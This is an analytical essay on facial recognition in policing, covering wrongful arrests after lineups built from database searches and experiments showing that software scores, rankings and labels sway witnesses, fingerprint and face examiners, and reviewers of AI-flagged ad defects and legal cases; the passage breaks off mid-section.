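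A double-blind procedure doesn't solve this problem, because a witness doesn't need a hint to pick the face that looks most like the one they remember. Gary Wells told the Washington Post that the resemblance may be too close for many people to tell the difference: "Of course they're going to pick him."

Other standard safeguards don't do much better. Copying a distinctive feature onto the fillers or covering it, as Colloff and colleagues did, can't help when the resemblance is spread over the whole face. Fillers who match the witness's description can still differ from the culprit in the eyes, jaw and nose, and the lookalike may resemble the culprit more closely on those features than any filler does.

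If the police took the fillers from the same candidate list so that all six faces resembled the culprit, any of those fillers might be the culprit. The police could not safely call it a mistake if the witness picked one.

The ACLU's brief calls these lineups inherently suggestive. The term fits if the detective gives hints or chooses poor fillers. But if the witness picks the lookalike from memory, the witness has made the same mistake as the software without being influenced, and the confirmation still adds much less evidence than it appears to.

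### An experiment with lineups built from a search

Very few researchers have tested such lineups. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, as the first experiment on how the size of the searched database affects the witness.

In one experiment, 104 people at the University of Notre Dame learned the faces of several supposed culprits. For each culprit, participants studied one photograph of him, then sorted eight more into pictures of him and pictures of other people, and could not continue until they had sorted all eight correctly. After a one-minute break, they looked at six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed him.

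Some of the lineups included the culprit. In the rest, the researchers replaced him with the top match from a face search on a photograph of him, after excluding his own pictures from the results. The database held 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. Each culprit's lineups all used the same five fillers.

| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
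|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Innocent top match from 500 photographs | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Innocent top match from 5,000 photographs | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Innocent top match from 24,000 photographs | 20% | 42% | 38% |

The top match from either of the smaller databases drew only slightly more picks than the average filler, who drew 6% or 7%. The top match from the largest database drew more than twice as many as the average filler. It was also much more similar to the culprit by the software's measure, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for the top match from the smallest database.

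Participants picked a guilty suspect nearly seven times as often as an innocent one with the smallest database, but less than three times as often with the largest. If half the suspects police put in lineups after a search are guilty, a witness who picks the suspect would be right roughly 87% of the time with the smallest database and 73% with the largest. If one in ten is guilty, those figures fall to 43% and 23%. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, once said that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. He was speaking loosely, but if only 4% of leads were right, a witness's pick with the largest database would be right about 10% of the time.

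One reason to be careful with this result is that it rests on only 21 picks of the innocent suspect in the lineups from the largest database. Something besides database size may also have contributed, since those photographs came from a later release of the collection than the others, and a tenfold increase in size from 500 to 5,000 had made almost no difference. The people who saw these lineups also took part in the second half of the study, when no lineup contained the culprit. Perhaps they were readier to pick somebody, which would explain why picks of fillers rose too, but not why the suspect's share of all picks rose from 20% (35 of 173) to 32% (21 of 65).

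Argueta and colleagues also conclude that a larger database makes witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 for picks from the lineups with the closest lookalikes, compared with 5.8 and 5.4 for the other two kinds of lineup without the culprit. Only the difference between 6.2 and 5.4 was statistically significant, and these averages include picks of fillers.

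In other ways, the suspect was probably at less risk in the experiment than in police practice. The same software selected the fillers, from faces it ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to the culprit, whereas an officer chose Woodruff's fillers by hand. Real databases are also far bigger. The search that led to Robert Williams covered about 49 million photographs. A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but if he isn't there, it is also more likely to contain someone who looks almost exactly like him. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect on witnesses to be considerably stronger at that scale, which seems likely, although nobody has tested it.

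### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform in Pagedale, near St. Louis, and left him with a brain injury. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed.

A camera on the side of a parked bus had filmed the attackers. Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, studied the grainy video, asked at homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman, who said he remembered almost nothing. Months later Shute tried a facial recognition search of more than 250,000 local arrest photos. The man in the image he used had his hood up and a surgical mask over part of his face. According to the program's manual, users needed a high-quality image, and the city's policy included a warning not to base any decision on the results alone.

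The search returned several people. Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the platform and no history of violent offences. His photograph was in the database because police had arrested him for traffic violations and on a burglary charge that prosecutors later dropped.

On 9 August 2021, eight months after the attack, officers brought photographs of six men to Feldman's apartment building. Feldman told them he still remembered very little. He has since said that he felt cornered. Body camera footage shows him discarding the photographs one at a time until he had two left, one of Gatlin and one of another Black man with a noticeably lighter complexion. He then put Gatlin's on the discard pile, pointed to the other man and said, "I want to say it's him."

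The detectives didn't immediately accept this. A few moments later Feldman took Gatlin's photograph back and said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. Matthew Welle, a St. Louis city detective, told him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. The two men's complexions were obviously different, so this suggestion wasn't neutral. When Feldman said the attacker might have worn a hat or a stocking cap, Welle encouraged him to put his hands on the photographs and picture both men wearing one. Feldman picked Gatlin and looked at the officer expectantly. Welle said "Okay!" and had him circle the photograph and sign his name.

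The police had brought in a third officer to run the lineup impartially, but this made no difference because Welle, who knew who the suspect was, also took part. In a double-blind lineup, nobody who speaks to the witness can know who the suspect is, whether or not they are officially in charge.

The lookalike problem probably had little to do with Feldman's choice, since he had almost no memory of his attacker's face for Gatlin's to match. The fillers worked as intended, because Feldman first pointed to one of them and so gave the police good evidence that he couldn't recognise his attacker. Welle treated that answer as a step towards the right one, which fits the pattern Kovera and Evelo found in their review.

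Feldman's choice was the only evidence against Gatlin when police filed their complaint six days later. They wrote that Gatlin "has been identified" without explaining how, so nobody reading the complaint could have known about the masked face, the brain injury or the other man. Gatlin couldn't pay a $75,000 cash bond and went to jail.

Accounts differ on how long he was there. The Post says 16 months, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release and had to go back. The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* says 17 months, and ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) says about two years. The Post's figure is probably the safest because the paper also describes his release and return.

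Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, learned about the search from the police report and began investigating how such software works. The defence didn't get the body-camera video until months after the arrest, when an officer mentioned it in a deposition. A police report had referred to it, but the prosecutor had apparently not noticed. Judge Brian May watched the video at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used. He found that the detectives had pressed Feldman for an answer after he said he couldn't remember, and that Welle had suggested which photograph showed their suspect. At the same hearing, Lima asked whether Shute thought this was a reliable way to get a legitimate identification. Shute answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

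### The arrest of Robert Williams

Gatlin's witness had at least been present at the crime. In Detroit, police asked for confirmation from somebody who had only watched the video.

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Robert Williams's side of his lawsuit against the city, the cameras filmed the thief from above and at a distance, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later a detective sent a still from the footage for a facial recognition search. The search returned 243 candidates, and a Michigan State Police examiner chose the ninth-ranked, a photo of Williams. She later said in a deposition that his facial hair, lips and cheeks matched the thief's well.

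It should have worried her that the matching photograph came from an expired driving licence, while the state's newer licence photograph of Williams had not come up as a likely match. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the matched person's other photographs don't also rank highly, the person in the surveillance image may not be in the database.

The report to the Detroit police named Williams and stated in capital letters that he was only a lead. It left out his similarity score and the other candidates, and the police didn't ask for them. Donald Bussa, who had taken over the case, put Williams's current licence photograph in a lineup with five fillers. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola didn't want to make its staff appear in court, and Bussa couldn't get any of them to view the lineup. So he turned to a security consultant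 who worked for the shop and had never seen the thief in person.

Another detective told the consultant that facial recognition had already found a match. The consultant was allowed to hold a still from the video beside the photographs while she chose. Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood within a few feet of her. She picked Williams. Nobody recorded the procedure or asked how confident she was. Bussa requested a warrant the same day and didn't mention that the consultant hadn't seen the crime. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

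This was a lineup in name only, because it did not test anybody's memory. The software, the examiner and the consultant had all worked from the same poor video, and both people knew what the software had returned. The warrant request presented their results as a facial recognition "hit" and an identification. The salesperson might have known something about the thief's appearance that wasn't on the video, but the consultant could not, so even a perfectly run procedure would not have fixed this.

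Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to change its rules. Police had arrested Woodruff in 2023 after the same sequence of search, lineup and warrant. The image of the thief showed a woman in a hat looking to one side. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the victim hadn't described the thief as pregnant. Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup" by presenting the person who looks most like the suspect.

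### How often does this happen?

The Washington Post identified 75 US police departments that used facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those departments provided enough detail for reporters to see whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those arrests broke the departments' own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

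The Post's finding is about careless procedure, and we can't infer from it how many of those people were innocent. Of the four people police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested this way, one pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published. The 23 departments also weren't a random sample. Few departments keep detailed records of their searches, and those that do may well be more careful than the rest.

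The best-known count of wrongful arrests, by Yu and Wessler, stood at fourteen in the spring of 2026. In at least seven of those cases, police had gone from a facial recognition search to a tainted lineup. Argueta and colleagues list nine people whom witnesses wrongly picked from such lineups. Their list includes Alonzo Sawyer, but the Post reports that police got his identification confirmed by pressing a probation officer who knew him.

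Several other cases have come to light that are not among the fourteen:

- ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail after the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, relied on a wrong result. He appears to be Jalil Richardson, whom Argueta and colleagues name.
- In Minnesota, Kylese Perryman has sued over a false arrest and asked a court to stop the police from identifying suspects by facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Minnesota.
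- ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Florence police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead.

That makes at least seventeen by late 2026, though the total depends on what one counts. The Post included Jason Vernau, who spent three days in custody over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software correctly identified him as the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. Yu and Wessler, who count wrong matches, leave him out.

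We can't calculate an error rate from the seventeen mistakes on these lists, because nobody knows how many searches American police run, how many lead to an arrest, or how many of those arrests are correct. The true number of mistakes is surely higher, because police and prosecutors rarely disclose the search, and when the Post investigated, only seven states had laws that explicitly required them to. Gatlin's lawyer found out because the police report happened to mention it. A defendant who never hears about the search has little reason to suspect that the software picked a lookalike, and one who pleads guilty to get out of jail won't appear on any list.

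The lists are more useful for learning how the mistakes happen. Four of the fourteen people on Yu and Wessler's list lived far from the crime. Angela Lipps, for example, was at home in Tennessee when police in Fargo, North Dakota, sought her for bank thefts. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent six months in detention. In an ordinary investigation, people usually become suspects because they had some opportunity to commit the crime. A search of a large database can produce a suspect a thousand miles away, so the detective has to check for opportunity afterward.

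Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match are Black, including seven of the eight in the Post's count. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. The ACLU says Black people are also overrepresented in arrest databases, which gives a search more chances to find an innocent Black lookalike. We can't tell from the known cases how much either cause contributed.

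### The police case for the tool

Police use facial recognition because it can give them a name when they have nothing else. They credit it with helping to solve many hard cases, including the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, where federal investigators also gathered phone location data and social media posts and secured more than 1,200 convictions. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but no independent study has measured its accuracy as police use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

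Witnesses were identifying the wrong person long before police had facial recognition software. The National Registry of Exonerations, a database of overturned convictions, lists 986 cases since 1989 in which a witness did so. Wanted posters can also lead police to lookalikes, because people call in to name someone who resembles the picture. But callers choose from the people they know, while a facial recognition search draws on thousands or millions of faces.

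Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, compared software with witnesses. They showed 237 people six videos of real crimes and tested them on lineups of six photographs, some with the culprit and some with an innocent man in his place. They also ran FaceNet, a freely available face recognition program from Google, on frames from the videos and the same lineup photographs. The software was better than the people at telling culprits from innocent suspects, regardless of the video's clarity or the culprit's race. Its matches were accurate when its similarity scores were highest.

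That is good evidence for using software to look for suspects. It is much weaker evidence about lineups that follow a search, because the researchers chose the innocent suspects from a fairly small set of faces that people had rated for similarity. The average ratings were only about 17 to 35 out of 100. Neither FaceNet nor the witnesses had to reject the closest lookalike in a database of millions. If software really is better than witnesses at comparing faces, that is also a reason to doubt that a witness can catch its mistakes, since the software would probably have avoided the easy ones.

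Police forces generally agree that a search result needs checking. The St. Louis County police say they train officers to find independent evidence, and the Michigan State Police say they rely on investigators to corroborate the leads they send out. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor responsible for Florence, is more relaxed and trusts officers to use common sense when comparing photographs. The disagreement is about what counts as a check. Having an officer or a witness judge the face again is a poor check, because a lookalike is likely to pass it.

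Evidence unrelated to the face is much better, and in many of the known cases it was easy to get. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, and the man in the image did not. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else.

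## Do examiners see a closer match when the software reports one?

An officer who compares a search result with a surveillance image can see both pictures at once and, unlike a witness, doesn't have to rely on memory. Experiments with fingerprints and faces have found that this only partly protects people from suggestion.

### Fingerprints at the top of the list

A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged or incomplete. An examiner can enter it into an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), software that searches a database and lists the most similar prints, starting with the closest. The examiner compares the listed prints with the one from the scene and decides whether any match. When the search finds the right person, that person's print is usually at the top of the list.

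Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information*, reported an experiment on how the order of prints in a list affects examiners. Dror and three colleagues published what appears to be the same experiment in a journal in 2012. The researchers gave 23 working examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 prints, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

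According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list. The position of the matching print affected how often they wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. They also made more false matches with prints at the top, sometimes when the right print was further down.

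In ordinary casework, it makes sense for examiners to look hardest at the top print because it is the most likely match. This habit does harm when the software ranks the wrong person first, which always happens when the right person isn't in the database. But the experiment doesn't prove that the ranking changed how the prints looked to examiners. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the first convincing print will make most false matches near the top, even if the order doesn't change how the prints look.

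Hurried comparisons could explain some of the missed matches. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) recorded where 121 examiners looked during 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners missed a match that most of their peers would have found, they had usually spent less time on it and looked at fewer parts of the prints.

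Dror and Wertheim's examiners reacted to the order of the prints but not to the scores of the matching prints. The practitioners Gibb and Riemen (2023) still warn in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that a score can bias the comparison, and they describe a plan to hide the scores and shuffle the list.

### Random scores beside innocent faces

In the 2025 experiment on simulated facial recognition searches, 149 American adults recruited online played the part of facial examiners. In each of two tasks, they saw a real surveillance image of a suspect and three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers had in fact found the candidates with a reverse image search, and all three were presumably innocent. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then separately picked one as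 the culprit or chose "none of them".

In one task, each candidate came with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, each came with a one-line biography. One man was described as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison when this crime took place, and one as having served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies at random.

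| Detail shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed the ratings but not whom people picked. The 110 people who picked someone in that task spread their picks almost evenly across the three scores. The biographies' overall effect on the ratings narrowly missed statistical significance, but the man with the criminal record drew about half of the 84 identifications.

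If a high score really made a face look more like the culprit's, more people should have picked that face. Some participants may have raised their similarity ratings out of deference to the software, since they had read that a higher score meant greater similarity according to the software. The criminal record could also have had its effect without changing how the face looked to them. Participants were deciding who had committed the crime, and a record of similar crimes is a reason to suspect someone, whatever he looks like. An examiner who reasons this way is double-counting, since the detective already knows about the record.

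The experiment can't show that biographies influence people more than scores do. All the faces with scores were White and all the faces with biographies were Black, while 69% of the participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and bias tends to be stronger when a comparison is hard. The Black candidates were also closer to a three-way tie, which left more room for the biography to affect the choice. In a pilot test with 91 students, their average similarity to the suspect ranged from 2.69 to 3.07, while the White candidates' ranged from 2.95 to 3.73. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the scores, because with only 110 identifications, the margin of error on the top-scoring candidate's 34.5% is about nine percentage points either way.

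Many participants were not paying close attention. At the end they had to pick out the true statements from six about the candidates, and 128 of the 149 made at least two errors. The researchers had planned to exclude them but kept everyone. Of the 84 people who identified someone in the biography task, 22 picked the man who had been in prison at the time. Perhaps they noticed the word "prison" but not the date. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so it probably didn't create the ones the researchers found, but it makes the lack of an effect on identifications less informative.

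Neither task included the culprit, so every identification was an error. In the first task, 74% of participants accused an innocent man, and in the second, 57% did. The experiment therefore can't show whether a score helps people find a guilty suspect, as a real score often should. It also can't show whether participants became generally more willing to accept high-scoring faces or less able to tell right matches from wrong ones.

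### A change in perception or a lower standard?

An earlier experiment did separate these two effects. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who compared 12 difficult pairs of faces. Half of the pairs showed the same person twice, and half showed two different people. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they were told was the decision of a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no information.

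| Label | Accepted a true match | Accepted a false match | Likelihood ratio of a "same" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which assumes that each pair gives the viewer some impression of similarity, and that the viewer answers "same" if the impression exceeds a certain standard. If *H* is the share of true matches accepted, *F* is the share of false matches accepted, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

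ability to tell the pairs apart: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

strictness of the standard: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Ability was 1.24 with the "same person" label and 1.38 with the "different people" label, a difference that could easily be chance. Strictness was 0.05 with the first label and 0.27 with the second, a statistically significant difference. Fysh and Bindemann, who had found a similar effect in 2018, suggested that labels distracted people from the faces. Distraction should have reduced ability, so Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels instead made people more willing to give the suggested answer.

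Decisions attributed to a person swayed volunteers as much as those attributed to a computer, so the effect is not specific to machines. This was true even though volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. The effect seems to grow when faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels had more influence when the people in the photographs wore masks. Similarly, lineup administrators' cues do the most harm when the witness's memory is weak.

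This analysis still can't show whether people see a closer match. Suppose the label "same person" makes every pair look more alike by the same small amount. People would then accept more true matches and more false ones. They would give identical answers if the faces looked the same as before but they had lowered their standard by that amount.

An experiment on time pressure provides better evidence. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 lay people saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants gave an answer, read the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again without seeing the photographs again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

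Participants' overall accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% of its original level, depending on the viewing time. Participants could not have seen a closer match, because the faces were no longer visible, though they may have remembered them as more alike. Suggestion can evidently change a decision after people have stopped looking. The ratings in the 2025 experiment show that people report a closer match when the software does, but they may not see one.

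In the same experiment, people switched to the system's answer most often when they were unsure of their own, but being unsure didn't help them notice the system's mistakes. They switched after 30% of their initial guesses when the system was right and after 33% when it was wrong. After answers they had called definite, they switched 6.7% of the time in both cases.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

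A reviewer can improve on a good system only by correcting its mistakes while leaving its right answers alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested whether people can do this. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with a system's answer on the screen. The researchers modelled the system on a real neural network, which made no mistakes on these pairs, so they changed some of its most borderline answers into errors.

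Each row of the table gives the average accuracy of a separate group of 45 to 53 people.

| System's accuracy | What participants knew | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Its accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Its accuracy, and a similarity score for each pair | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Only that it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
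| 54.8% | Its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Only that it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The good systems helped people a lot, but people with a good system still did much worse than the system alone. The 97.6% accurate system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, while the people in the first row were wrong on about 14. Even if they accepted both of its mistakes, they must have overruled roughly 12 of its correct answers. They also tended to accept its mistakes. On the pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when the photographs showed one person and about 15 when they showed two people, though this rests on only four pairs.

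In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock tested whether people miss a system's mistakes only because they would have made the same ones themselves. The system made mistakes only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people got right without help. Participants still often failed to correct it, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

Adding a similarity score to the system's answer made no significant difference. People with the 54.8% accurate system did no worse than before, even when they didn't know how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can partly gauge a system's quality from experience. They may be right, but people could also have followed the poor system as readily as the good one, with the gains and losses nearly cancelling out. In the third row, the 92.9% accurate system raised accuracy by 7.4 points. If each right answer helped about as much as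 each wrong one hurt, the 54.8% accurate system, trusted just as much, would raise accuracy by less than one point, which the experiment was too small to detect.

The people in the first row would have done best to accept every answer the system gave, unlike a witness given a hint by an officer. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) also found that the software both helped and biased people, in a task where few pairs showed different people. The people in Hua and colleagues' experiment fell well short of their system's 92.3%, however long they saw the faces.

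A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the result. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) used pairs from the same face test, but took the ratings of 73 people who had worked without a machine's answer, including 27 forensic face examiners, and averaged each person's ratings with the machine's. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. The machine scored 0.947. Averaging usually improved on that if the person scored at least about 0.855, and mostly made the result worse if the person scored lower. Averaging the machine with only the people above that threshold, and using the machine alone in place of the rest, gave an average score of 0.969.

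They chose the line to suit the same data, so 0.969 may be a little high. A better machine would also leave people less to contribute. Still, many of these people knew something that the machine had missed, and a simple average made use of it. The people in Carragher and Hancock's experiments probably did too, but when they had the final say, they also added many mistakes of their own.

### How hard are the software's real mistakes?

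Simulated mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people false matches from four commercial face recognition programs, mixed with some true matches. Nobody saw a program's answer, so any mistake a person shared with a program was not due to its influence.

Such programs declare a match when the similarity score passes a threshold. At the lower security setting in this study, a program would wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. At the higher setting, the rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lower setting and 21% of those from the higher. They accepted 67% of the true matches. A reviewer's agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 8 at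 the lower setting and about 3 at the higher.

Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings make human review less effective. A strict setting is still much safer overall, because it sends reviewers about a hundredth as many false matches, and they accept a share of them that is only two and a half times as large. But an organisation that adopts a more accurate program can't assume its reviewers will catch the same proportion of the remaining mistakes. At the stricter setting, the share of false matches that reviewers accepted also varied nearly twofold among the four programs, although they were about equally accurate.

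All the photographs were clear, frontal portraits. Each reviewer judged only 12 pairs, nine of them false matches, which may have made reviewers more suspicious than usual. People would probably accept more false matches than these reviewers did if the images came from poor surveillance footage and the program's answer was in view.

### Are trained examiners harder to sway?

Expertise can make people more accurate but still leave them open to suggestion. In 2006 Itiel Dror and David Charlton asked fingerprint examiners to look again at prints they had already judged, this time telling them either that the suspect had confessed or that he had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, and did so more often when the prints were difficult.

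Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, studied what happens when one examiner checks another's conclusion, a task similar to reviewing an AI's answer. Fingerprint specialists who were given information pointing to a conclusion gave fewer definite answers, and fewer wrong ones, than specialists who had no such information. Lay people in a later, similar experiment were more easily swayed and tended to make mistakes when the information pointed to the wrong answer.

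The specialists seem to have responded to suggestion by becoming more cautious. That protects innocent people, but an examiner who won't commit to an answer may also let a guilty person go. Fingerprint examiners already apply a high standard. In a test using prints returned by an FBI database search, 156 practising examiners wrongly declared a match in only 0.2% of the comparisons between different people's prints. A small shift in such a high standard produces few extra false matches, but Thompson's calculations showed that it can still halve the value of each match as evidence.

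Qualifications may reduce the influence as well. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether prints from crime scenes were good enough to use. Examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw another person's print beside the one in question, but the context influenced certified examiners less. In a 2019 experiment at a mock crime scene, however, misleading information affected experienced investigators as much as students.

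These studies measured how people react to case information or to another person's conclusion. The best evidence on how trained examiners react to software is the list experiment by Dror and colleagues, which found that the order of a list affects them. The experiments with a facial recognition system's scores or decisions used lay people, so it is still unknown how far trained face examiners would follow a wrong score or decision. These examiners are usually more accurate than other people and more cautious about declaring a match, which should help them.

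But many of the people who check facial recognition results are not trained examiners. In a 2015 experiment that Carragher and Hancock describe, passport officers who used such software at work tried to find a person in lists of eight candidates. They were wrong more than half the time, as were students who took the same test. A 2023 US government report found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

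## Are people swayed when they review AI findings, labels and drafts?

People who oversee AI systems have longer and messier tasks than deciding whether two faces match. They check things such as a list of faults in a video, a set of legal findings or a draft report. In most studies the AI sways them, even though they can usually go back to the original material, which ought to make them harder to sway. Even so, they often do better work with the AI than without it.

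### Faults in video advertisements

Agarwaal and colleagues studied five of a company's own reviewers as they checked AI output at work. In the main review, which covered 120 advertisements, the reviewers accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings about products. In a separate test, only 46% of the judge's flags were right, but the two figures don't cover the same items.

The 46% comes from a test in which 26 of the AI judge's 56 flags were correct. The test used scenes from other ads, which people had labelled before any AI judge existed. The 46% is a share of flagged scenes, while the 75% is a share of findings. The main review may also have contained more defects, since the AI judge flagged 70% of its scenes, compared with 47% in the test. The test left out 26 scenes on which the labellers disagreed, which were probably hard cases.

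For a closer comparison, two people reviewed 60 of the same ads with the findings hidden. Of the scenes that the AI judge had flagged for a product fault, one person marked 36% as faulty and the other 26%. By their standard, most of the findings that reviewers accepted were wrong. They marked 26% of all scenes on average, close to the 24% that labellers had called defective in the separate test, which makes it less likely that the main review contained far more defects. But people working alone surely miss real faults, and these two barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The true share of correct flags is probably somewhere between their figures and 75%.

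One of the two had also taken part in the main review. This person marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings on screen and, about two weeks later, in 19% of the same scenes without them. Any memory of the findings should have narrowed the gap. Fatigue explains some of the gap, because without the findings the reviewer sped up from a median of 4.4 minutes per ad to 1.5, and marked only 12% of scenes in the last 20 ads. But even in the first 20 ads, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes without the findings and 61% with them.

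The findings also helped people notice problems that are easy to overlook, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers or a misplaced suitcase wheel in a generated ad. Among scenes that several people reviewed, 90% of the product problems that the AI judge had missed were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of the problems it had flagged. Spending more time didn't have the same effect. Reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time for reviews with findings, marked 35% of scenes. In the main review, 65% of scenes in the same ads were marked by a majority of reviewers.

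The reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about mispronounced words. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product, but only 61% of those about its shape, colour, logo or markings. It is easier to hear whether a narrator mispronounced a word, or see whether a label is gibberish, than to decide whether a strap is slightly the wrong shade. When the judgment is harder, a reviewer may give the AI the benefit of the doubt, much as a witness with a weak memory is swayed by a hint. The study can't confirm this, because nobody knows which findings were right.

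The company had set the product judge to catch nearly every defect and accepted many false alarms, reasoning that a false alarm takes one click to reject. That works only if reviewers reject them. At a stricter setting, 71% of the judge's flags in the separate test would have been right, but it would have caught only 15 of the 29 defective scenes. The company rejects an ad if the product is wrong in any scene. By the majority's marks, this rule alone would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads, and if reviewers were too willing to agree with the judge, some of those rejected ads would have been good.

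### Checking debt cases for a court

Unlike the advertising study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) had reliable answers for the cases under review. A default judgment is a ruling for the person who sued, made because the other side never responded. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys who check debt collectors' requests for these rulings spend about four minutes on each request. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment.

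The researchers built an AI assistant that reads the case file and decides whether the case meets each of seven requirements. It briefly explains each decision and quotes passages from the file, which the user can open and check. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Three research assistants separately judged every case, and the researchers used the majority view as the correct answer.

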